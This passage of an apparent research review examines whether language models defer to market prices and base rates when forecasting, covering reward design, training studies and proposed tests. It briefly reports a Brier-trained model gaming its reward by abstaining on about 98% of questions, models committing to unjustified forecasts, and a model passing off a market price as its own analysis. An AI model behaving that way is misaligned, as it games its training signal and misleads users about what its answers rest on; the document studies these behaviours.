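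On a second set of questions, the selector did better than the filter but worse than always abstaining, so a selector that works for currencies may need recalibrating before anyone uses it for elections. Tiwari and colleagues' blending method also leaves the forecasting model unchanged, and uses past results to estimate how much weight a forecast should get.

### Why forecasts need a different reward

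On a quiz, "I don't know" means the model lacks a fact that someone else could supply, but nobody knows which way the euro will move over the next three months. A reward that only distinguishes right, wrong and abstained answers handles such a question badly. According to *TIAR* (2026), the usual version, which scores these +1, −1 and 0, sets the threshold for answering at 50% confidence, however hard the questions are. One of two possible outcomes always has at least a 50% chance, so a model trained this way has no reason to abstain on a yes-or-no question and should always pick a direction for the euro.

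A penalty of 3 would make the model abstain whenever the probability was between 25% and 75%. The user would get no number on many questions for which a base rate or a market price exists, and neither penalty trains the model to give the base rate or price instead.

With a Brier reward, at least in principle, a model without further information does best by giving the baseline. The model states a probability $p$ and earns $1 - (p-y)^2$, or one minus the Brier score, once the outcome $y$ is known. Stating the true probability earns the most on average. For example, if the euro is equally likely to rise or fall, the best answer is 50%, which earns 0.75. Developers therefore don't need a separate reward for deferring.

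This works because the question fixes the event. On a quiz, the model chooses its own answer, and the Brier reward grades only its confidence in that answer, so it can get a perfect score by giving no real answer and stating zero confidence. This may be what happened in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), where a small model trained on math problems with a Brier reward abstained on about 98% of questions, compared with less than 2% with the other rewards shown. Xu and colleagues report that adding a Brier reward to the reward for a correct answer improves both accuracy and calibration.

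Outcomes are also a noisy training signal. GRPO, a common training algorithm, has the model answer each question several times and reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. If the euro happened to rise, the most confident forecast of a rise scores best, even if the true chance was 50%. The effects of luck cancel out only over many questions.

Some versions of GRPO cause a more serious problem because they also divide by the spread of the scores within the group. Suppose an event has a 60% chance and the model's forecasts are all close to 60%. With the plain Brier reward, the upward push when the event happens is proportional to 0.4, and the downward push when it doesn't is proportional to 0.6. Since the event happens 60% of the time, the two balance on average. Dividing by the spread makes the two pushes equally strong. Upward pushes are more common, so training moves the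 forecast towards 100% and can make the model overconfident, even though the reward favors honest probabilities.

### Forecasters trained on real events

Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, trained small models on resolved questions from Manifold and Metaculus and let them read old versions of Wikipedia pages. The models ended up forecasting 50% for every question. That forecast is extremely cautious, but it matches the base rate only if half of such questions resolve "yes". Levy blames the noise in single outcomes, and regrets not using Michael Bereket and Jure Leskovec's finding that GRPO gives better-calibrated forecasts when it doesn't divide by the spread of rewards.

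Levy had more success training models on Polymarket prices instead of outcomes. The models saw a news summary, usually without the price, and received a higher reward the closer their forecast was to the price. After training on up to 512 markets, models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters matched the prices better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. This training moves a model towards the market baseline by design, and could help with questions that have no market but resemble ones that do. It can't teach the model to correct the market, because a forecast that was better than the price would get a lower reward than one that matched it.

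Training on outcomes can work with more data. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) used 10,000 real and 90,000 synthetic questions. Its best system averaged seven runs and had a Brier score of 0.190, significantly better than much larger models. In simulated bets on Polymarket, it earned $52, a return of 10%. This small profit is encouraging but far from proof that the system can beat the market.

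*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest comparison with simple baselines. The researchers trained an open Qwen model with a Brier reward on 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions. The model could search the web for information from before each forecast date but couldn't see the market price. They then tested it on 265 later questions, 104 of which had a market price between 30% and 70%.

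| Forecaster, without the price | Brier score, all questions | Price between 30% and 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen model | 0.254 | 0.274 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.256 | 0.281 |
| Three other frontier models | 0.273 to 0.286 | 0.295 to 0.319 |
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Market price | 0.189 | 0.232 |

The trained model scored better than every frontier model tested, at about 5% of the cost, though its lead over Claude Opus 4.5 was tiny. But answering 50% every time would have scored slightly better across all questions and clearly better on the uncertain ones. Afifi and colleagues removed questions with a price below 10% or above 90%, which made the set harder than a typical one. A constant base rate from earlier questions would also have been a useful comparison.

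When the models could look up the market price, all of them moved close to it, scoring between 0.186 and 0.215, and none reliably beat it. Access to the price improved the frontier models' scores by 0.055 to 0.075, several times as much as any training effect in the study. For questions with a market, an assistant therefore gains much more from looking up the price than from this kind of training.

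Training made the model better calibrated. The average gap between its stated probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 0.185 to 0.128. The model also gave a forecast almost every time, up from 79% before training. The reward explains this increase well, because declining earned 0.55 while saying 50% earned 0.75. A developer who wants a model to give a baseline instead of abstaining can likewise score the baseline higher.

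None of these studies measured how much weight the models gave their own view, so we can't tell from better calibration whether they learned to defer where they have no advantage over the baseline. In one recorded example, a trained model had tools for looking up the market price but never used them. If developers showed a model the baseline during training and then scored its final forecast on the outcome, its best policy would be to move away from the baseline only as far as its own information justified. *TimeSeek* proposes a similar idea for future work, a forecaster that learns when to search, predict or defer.

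### Human forecasters who leave the consensus

Professional forecasters also have reasons to avoid the most accurate answer. In *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (1999), David Laster, Paul Bennett and In Sun Geoum modeled forecasters whose pay depends on publicity as well as accuracy. Forecasters get little attention for a correct forecast that everyone else also made, but may become famous if they alone are right.

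Suppose ten forecasters all believe that the chance of a recession is 20%, and those who call the outcome correctly share a prize of $100. If all ten predict no recession, each expects $8. One who switches to predicting a recession expects $20. No one gains by switching once two predict a recession and eight don't, because everyone then expects $10. Two forecasters therefore publicly predict a recession they consider unlikely, although all ten have the same information.

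Laster and colleagues found support for this in 20 years of forecasts of American economic growth. The consensus was more accurate than almost every individual forecaster, yet many forecasters regularly moved well away from it. Those in industries where publicity should matter most moved furthest, as the model predicts.

Preference training has a similar weakness, since it can reward an answer for something other than accuracy. But the human forecasters earn their prize only if they turn out to be right, and their reward depends on what others say. A language model in preference training has no such reason to differ from its copies. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, found that it makes copies more alike. In one pair of 8-billion-parameter models, a common form of preference training raised the correlation between copies'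 errors from 0.56 to 0.80. With a correlation of 0.70, ten copies provide only as much independent information as

$$\frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.70} \approx 1.4$$

forecasters. These figures come from quiz questions, so the effect on real forecasts could be smaller or larger. If it carries over, users who ask the same assistant about the euro would tend to receive the same unjustified direction, while publicity-seeking economists would give them a range of views.

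### Causes that remain unproved

These experiments don't establish that preference training is the reason commercial assistants give confident forecasts. They used open reward models, and the largest companies may already correct for a bias against hedging in their own. The most direct evidence of a cause comes from Leng and colleagues, who compared models before and after preference training, but they tested small models on multiple-choice questions.

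The effect of right-or-wrong grading on commercial assistants is also uncertain. Mohamadi and colleagues showed that changing the penalty in training changes how often small models abstain. The eleven frontier models did not respond to stated penalties, which is consistent with right-or-wrong grading having trained them to guess, but they may also have overestimated their chance of being right or failed to apply the scoring rule.

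A developer could test both causes by training several copies of one model that differ only in the reward. Judges could score one copy's forecasts before the outcome is known, while another copy could be rewarded by Brier score afterward. On quiz questions, the developer could penalize one copy for wrong answers and not penalize another. All the copies would then answer the same questions about exchange rates, elections and tomorrow's weather. Their answers would show which reward makes a model overrule a baseline when it has no advantage over it, and whether any of the rewards also makes it abandon the forecasts it is good at.

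## Tests of whether a model defers when it should

A full test of deferring would show a model a baseline on questions where the model has an edge and on questions where it has none. No published study seems to do all of this. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) came closest, but it measured only whether a model tells a client that the answer is unpredictable or makes a forecast anyway.

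### Answer, search or decline

Aggarwal asked twelve frontier models whether a share price would be higher in ten trading days. The prompt cast the model as an analyst's assistant and let it give a probability, search the web, or decline by telling the client that no tool or analysis could reliably settle the question. The search tool returned nothing from after the date of the question, so it couldn't settle it either. The 40 cases were evenly split between rises and falls, and all came after the models' training data ended.

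Aggarwal counts a model as committing whenever it chooses to answer.

| What the model saw | Commitment |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 6.5% |
| The current price and an earlier one | 14.8% |
| A full panel of technical indicators | 54.0% |
| A full panel for a different company | 3.5% |

The panel listed statistics that traders calculate from past prices and trading volumes, such as moving averages. These statistics are available to all traders, so they should add almost no information about the direction of the next price move. Forecasts made with the full panel had a Brier score of 0.281, worse than the 0.250 from always forecasting 50%.

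However, the 54% overstates how badly the models would have misled a client, because even an answer of "50%" counts as commitment. With the full panel, the stated probabilities were on average only 7.7 points from 50%, up from 4.7 points with the question alone. Only 7.5% of responses were at least 15 points from 50%.

If the outcomes were coin flips, forecasts that close to 50% would raise the Brier score by roughly 0.01. The actual increase was 0.031, because the forecasts tended to be wrong about the direction. When the models put the chance of a rise at 55% to 65%, a rise happened 35.3% of the time. The models mostly followed recent trends and agreed with one another 90% of the time, so one period in which trends reversed could explain much of this.

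### Panels of invented numbers

In a separate experiment with 24 price questions, Aggarwal replaced numbers on the panel with figures from other dates and kept them consistent with one another. The models committed in 37.6% of cases with real data, 38.3% when only the indicators were false, and 36.8% when every number was false. Without the panel, the figure was 24.5%. (Aggarwal calls this last condition "no panel at all", but the description of the method shows that models still saw the price, its seven-day change and two indicators. This may be why it is so far above the 6.5% for a bare question.)

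Aggarwal concludes that the models commit because the panel looks authoritative, and that the information on it doesn't matter. The equal rates alone can't establish this, because the models had no way to tell the false numbers from real ones. A doctor who saw a convincing but false blood test would also treat it as real.

In a further test, which gives better evidence, commitment across seven models rose from 0% with no indicators to 5.4% with two, 32.1% with four and 50.0% with seven, although extra indicators of this kind shouldn't make a price much easier to predict. But a professional look isn't enough to raise commitment, since models committed less when shown the full panel for the wrong company than when shown no panel.

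### Differences between models

Aggarwal also asked about cryptocurrency prices 30 days ahead, upcoming sports matches, and rain ten days ahead. With the fullest panel in that experiment, the models behaved very differently:

| Model | Answered | Searched | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 86.1% | 1.4% | 12.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 70.8% | 27.8% | 1.4% |
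| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 48.6% | 29.2% | 19.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 19.4% | 25.0% | 55.6% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.1% | 0.0% | 87.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0% | 33.3% | 66.7% |

Capability doesn't explain the pattern. GPT-5.4 mini and the larger GPT-5.4 both answered every question, while Haiku, the smallest of the three Claude models, answered none.

A model's behavior in one experiment was also a poor predictor of its behavior in another. In the fabrication experiment, Haiku committed on 45.8% of the real panels and Opus on 12.5%, the reverse of their order in the table. Aggarwal attributes this to the different questions. Almost all of the increase in that experiment came from the three Claude models. Four others never committed, although one mostly gave unreadable output, and three committed nearly every time. Hardly any model was therefore close to the average of 37.6%. None of the twelve models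 is among the strongest of late 2026.

### Safeguards and weaknesses

If a test contained only unpredictable questions, a model that declined everything would get a perfect score. Aggarwal therefore added questions that a model could answer from the same panels, such as whether an indicator was above 42.6. The twelve models never declined one of these, and all but one of their 859 answers were correct. They could read the panels, so confusion about the data doesn't explain their forecasts.

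The main score combines both kinds of question:

$$J = P(\text{decline} \mid \text{unpredictable}) - P(\text{decline} \mid \text{answerable})$$

A model that always declines scores 0 (1 − 1), as does one that always answers (0 − 0). GPT-5.4 scored 0 and Grok 4.3 scored 88 out of a possible 100 percentage points.

Aggarwal also scored other strategies that involve no understanding, and this exposed a flaw. All the unpredictable questions were about the future and all the answerable ones about the present, so declining whenever a question contains the word "will" scores a perfect 100. The same check ruled out another measure that Aggarwal had chosen in advance, because always declining scored 50 on it, above the target of 42.

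The study has a single author, though the code and all the model outputs are public. A more serious weakness is that Aggarwal recorded no outcomes for the sports and weather questions, and so could not confirm that they were unpredictable. The weather panel included a rain probability from meteorological models, which have some skill ten days ahead. A model that repeated a 24% probability from the panel was deferring to a good forecast, but the scoring counted this as a failure. Of the three added topics, weather had the largest increase in commitment, from 9.1% to 55.7%.

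The scoring also counts declining as the only right response. For a question about a share price, answering "about 50%" is just as honest and gives the client a number to plan with. The study therefore tests whether a model abstains, and a model that correctly gives the baseline could fail it.

### Asking the model to judge the question first

In another version, Aggarwal told the models to decide whether the answer was knowable before choosing what to do. With the full panel, they called the uncertainty irreducible 90% of the time. Across the bare and full-panel versions, they committed on only 4 of the 910 questions they had labeled that way (0.4%). Overall commitment with the full panel fell from 54.0% to 10.2%, with no measurable loss on answerable questions. An equally long instruction to be thorough and diligent lowered it only to 47.6%.

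Aggarwal concludes that the models can make the judgment but don't use it when deciding whether to answer. The instruction may also have worked simply by raising the subject, as Okumura's follow-up sentence about causes may have done. In pilot runs, the effect of the panel disappeared when the prompt mentioned that 50 meant a coin flip or offered an option labeled "unknowable". Either way, a developer can easily add such an instruction. A developer could tell an assistant that should defer to name the best available baseline and any reason to expect to do better than it, but this version needs to be tested separately.

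### Training on dice and coins

Aggarwal next trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 540 invented cases, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. Half of the unpredictable cases came with a panel of useless indicators. Matching cases had a panel that determined the answer, so the model couldn't succeed by declining whenever it saw a panel.

The trained model did not commit to an answer on any of the original 40 share-price questions, whatever panel it saw, though with only 40 cases the true rate could be as high as 8.8%. It also passed a test for whether a model simply declines questions about the future. It declined none of 48 answerable questions about the future, such as whether an alarm set for 25 minutes from now will ring before the hour, and it declined all 54 unknowable questions about the present, such as what a covered die shows.

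The training was much less reliable when the prompt asked for only a decision and a probability, with no room for reasoning. After one training run, the model no longer distinguished unpredictable questions from answerable ones. Across eleven trained versions, accuracy on answerable questions fell from 89–99% to 46–78%. Most versions still avoided forecasting the unpredictable, often by requesting a pointless search. But one version, trained on a slightly smaller set of cases, answered all 48 cryptocurrency and weather questions with probabilities that averaged 18.5 points from 50%, farther from 50% than the frontier models' probabilities on share prices.

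Aggarwal blames the format, which leaves no room for reasoning. The drop in accuracy on easy questions supports this explanation, but some of the comparisons also used different questions, so the format may not be the only cause. A company that makes its assistant reply in a fixed format should therefore test it in that format.

The training examples contained only two probabilities, 90% for yes and 10% for no, and the correct response to an unpredictable question was always to decline. No example taught the model to answer "50%" or repeat a market price. Training a model to defer would require examples whose correct answer is the baseline.

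### Choosing between an algorithm and an expert

An assistant may also have to choose which outside source to defer to, such as a statistical model or a human analyst. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) tested this in two ways in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*. In mid-2024, they first asked eight models to rate their trust in an algorithm and a human expert from 1 to 100 on 27 tasks, without giving a track record for either. Every model rated the human experts higher on average, by 5 to 31 points.

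They then showed the models ten past predictions from each source together with the outcomes, and told them to bet $100 on one source. One source was right 90% of the time and the other 50%. Now the models favored the algorithm, often when it was the worse source. In January 2026 the researchers repeated both tests with six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their regression results imply the following chances of betting on the better source in a typical task:

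| Models | Human is better | Algorithm is better |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller, 2024 | 31% | 78% |
| Larger, 2024 | 68% | 97% |
| Smaller, 2026 | 93% | 98% |
| Larger, 2026 | 96% | Over 99% |

The newer models nearly always chose correctly, and their remaining preference for the algorithm was of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.06). The average gap between their stated trust in the human and in the algorithm was now close to zero, and they rated the algorithm higher more often than the human. Findings from 2024 are therefore a poor guide to current models, and a model's stated trust in market prices doesn't establish what it will do when shown a price.

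Choosing which source to bet on was easier than deciding whether to defer to a market. Ten examples are usually enough to tell a source that is right 90% of the time from one right half the time, but detecting an edge over a market price can take hundreds of questions. The models also chose between two outside sources, so the experiment didn't test whether they would give up a forecast of their own.

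### Why abstention tests measure something else

*AbstentionBench* combines 20 datasets into a set of more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer outright. Most of them lack necessary information, rest on a false premise or depend on opinion. In one example, a user states a drug's dose per kilogram and asks how much to give a dog, but leaves out the dog's weight. The model should ask for the weight rather than defer to a baseline, because the dose for an average dog could harm a small one. Asking for the missing information wouldn't help with a forecast of the euro's exchange rate, because nobody can supply the future rate.

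One of the benchmark's six categories covers questions with no known answer, and models did better on it than on the other five. But the benchmark counts expressing uncertainty or adding caveats as abstaining, so "The euro will probably rise, though markets are uncertain" could pass as an abstention even though it predicts a direction without an edge.

Other researchers study how a model's confidence affects whether it abstains. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 1,000 four-choice factual questions, and it got 63.7% right. When they added an option to abstain and urged caution, it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and abstained on the rest. Per 100 questions, these changes avoided about 23 wrong answers but lost about 34 right ones. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was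 about 77%.

They also showed that confidence directly affects whether a model abstains. When they adjusted the internal activity of another model, Gemma 3 27B, to raise or lower its confidence, its abstention rate ranged from 7.0% to 66.5%. In another experiment, they told models to abstain below a stated level of confidence, which they varied from 0% to 100%. Gemma hardly reacted to the wording they used for GPT-4o, so they tried 20 paraphrases and chose one that worked. Someone who tests a model with only one wording could mistake a badly understood instruction for overconfidence.

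A confidence threshold can't determine when a model should defer, because it leaves out the baseline. A model may be 95% sure that an event will happen and still have no edge over a market price of 97%, or be 60% sure of rain and have an edge over a base rate of 50%.

To find out whether abstaining helps, researchers need to know what the model would otherwise have answered. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore asked models for a best guess after each abstention. When they told GPT-5 mini to say "I don't know" if uncertain, it abstained on 71% of factual questions. This withheld 88% of its wrong answers but also 53% of its correct ones. Researchers likewise need the model's own forecast to test whether deferring helps.

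### A two-forecast protocol

Parts of these studies could be combined into a direct test of deferring. The following protocol is a proposal, and nobody seems to have run it as a whole:

1. Ask the model for an independent forecast, $f$, with the baseline hidden and search tools unable to find it.
2. Show the model the baseline, $g$, with its source, and ask for a final forecast, $h$.
3. Calculate how much of its own view the model kept.
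4. After the questions resolve, compare this with the weight that the model's record had earned.

The own-view weight is

$$w = \frac{h - g}{f - g}$$

Suppose the model first gives a rate cut a 55% chance, then sees a market price of 70% and settles on 64%. It started 15 points below the market and ended 6 points below it, so $w$ is 6/15, or 0.4.

The earned weight is the best weight, $w^*$, for questions of that kind. With $A$ again as the mean squared disagreement, any other weight raises the expected Brier score by

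$$A(w - w^*)^2$$

Suppose a model's view has an earned weight of 0.1, and its mean squared disagreement with the price it was shown is 0.04. If the model gives its own view a weight of 0.4, its mean squared error is 0.04 × (0.4 − 0.1)² = 0.0036 higher than that of the best blend. The best blend would have improved on the price by only 0.0004, so the model's final forecasts are 0.0032 worse than the price.

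Researchers already use similar measures for people. In an experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants who saw a recommendation from a company's AI moved an average of 38% of the way toward it, an own-view weight of 0.62. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024) describes an early version for language models, in which the prompt presented the median forecast of a human crowd as new information.

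Tiwari and colleagues came closest to running this protocol when they compared models' forecasts made with the baseline hidden and with it shown. When the models saw the baseline, their average distance from it was about 57% of what it was when the baseline was hidden, but the best weight on their independent forecasts was only about 0.13. The 57% is only a rough estimate of $w$, because it compares average distances from separate runs. Together, the figures suggest that the models were right to move toward the baseline but should have moved much further.

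### Getting a reliable weight

The formula for a single question breaks down if the two starting numbers are close. If the model says 69%, the market says 70% and the final answer is 72%, $w$ is −2, which is meaningless. It's better to estimate one weight for a whole group of questions:

$$\hat w = \frac{\sum (h-g)(f-g)}{\sum (f-g)^2}$$

This gives large disagreements more influence, which is appropriate because they also affect the Brier score most. If the model varies the weight on its own view across questions, the loss formula is no longer exact, so researchers should also score the final forecasts directly. A model that can identify the questions where its view is more accurate than the baseline may score better by varying the weight than by using any fixed one.

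Showing a model its own earlier answer can distort a test of deference. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models for the latitudes of cities, showed them advice from another model and let them change their answers. Gemma 3 12B changed 13.1% of its answers when it could see its first answer, but 32.5% when the researchers hid it. The models also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted their answers.

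The protocol should ask for the final forecast both with and without showing the model its first one. If the results differ a lot, the model may be defending its earlier answer rather than weighing the evidence. Another control would repeat the request without showing a baseline, to measure how much the forecast changes by chance.

A third control, modeled on Aggarwal's panel for the wrong company, would show the model the price of an unrelated contract to test whether it moves towards any number it sees rather than deferring to a baseline. Researchers could also attribute the same number to a market, an algorithm or a group of experts to test for the biases that Bo and colleagues found.

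### Questions on which the model should keep its view

If the model had no edge on any question, copying the baseline would be almost impossible to beat, just as copying the price outscores most entries on ForecastBench. The test therefore needs a second group of questions on which the model has earned a high weight. Suppose the earned weight is 0.1 in one group and 0.8 in the other, and the mean squared disagreement is 0.04 in both. The extra Brier score would be as follows.

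| Strategy | Earned weight 0.1 | Earned weight 0.8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the baseline | 0.0004 | 0.0256 | 0.0130 |
| Keep the independent forecast | 0.0324 | 0.0016 | 0.0170 |
| Always average the two | 0.0064 | 0.0036 | 0.0050 |
| Keep 0.2 in the first group and 0.7 in the second | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |

Copying now does badly, but averaging the two numbers still does fairly well, even though it involves no judgment. Researchers should therefore also report the difference between the weights in the two groups. This difference is zero for every strategy with a fixed weight, 0.5 for the model in the last row, and 0.7 for a perfect model. As with Aggarwal's $J$, a strategy earns no credit for treating all questions alike.

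Earlier results can help in choosing the questions. The system in *AIA Forecaster* received a much higher weight on the ForecastBench markets than against heavily traded prices, so one forecaster can supply questions for both groups. In *TimeSeek*, Claude Opus 4.5 with search had a skill of 29% against market prices on sport and 16% on economic data, but −61% on financial markets.

Researchers have to estimate the earned weights separately for each model, using questions outside the test. If they reused an old model's weights, a stronger model that rightly gave more weight to its own view would look overconfident.

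### Repeating the test under expert framing

Researchers could then repeat the test after giving the model an expert role, with and without permission to admit having no edge. They should collect new independent forecasts for each version, because a role can do harm in two ways. It might make the model keep more of its view after seeing the baseline, which raises $w$, or it might move the independent forecast further from the baseline. If a role doubles every disagreement with the baseline but adds no information, the earned weight halves, so a model that keeps the same share of its view gives it too much weight.

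A hundred questions would probably be enough to detect a role's effect on $w$. If the final forecast varies by about 5 points between identical runs, and the independent forecast is typically 20 points from the baseline, the standard error of $w$ is about 0.025, which is small enough to detect a rise from 0.1 to 0.2.

Researchers should also record what the model tells the user. If it declines to give a forecast, they can ask for one anyway, as Zong and colleagues did, but should count the refusal separately, since the user would have received no number. If it presents the market's 70% as its own analysis, it gives its own view zero weight and its forecast may be excellent, but the user would wrongly think that two independent sources agree.
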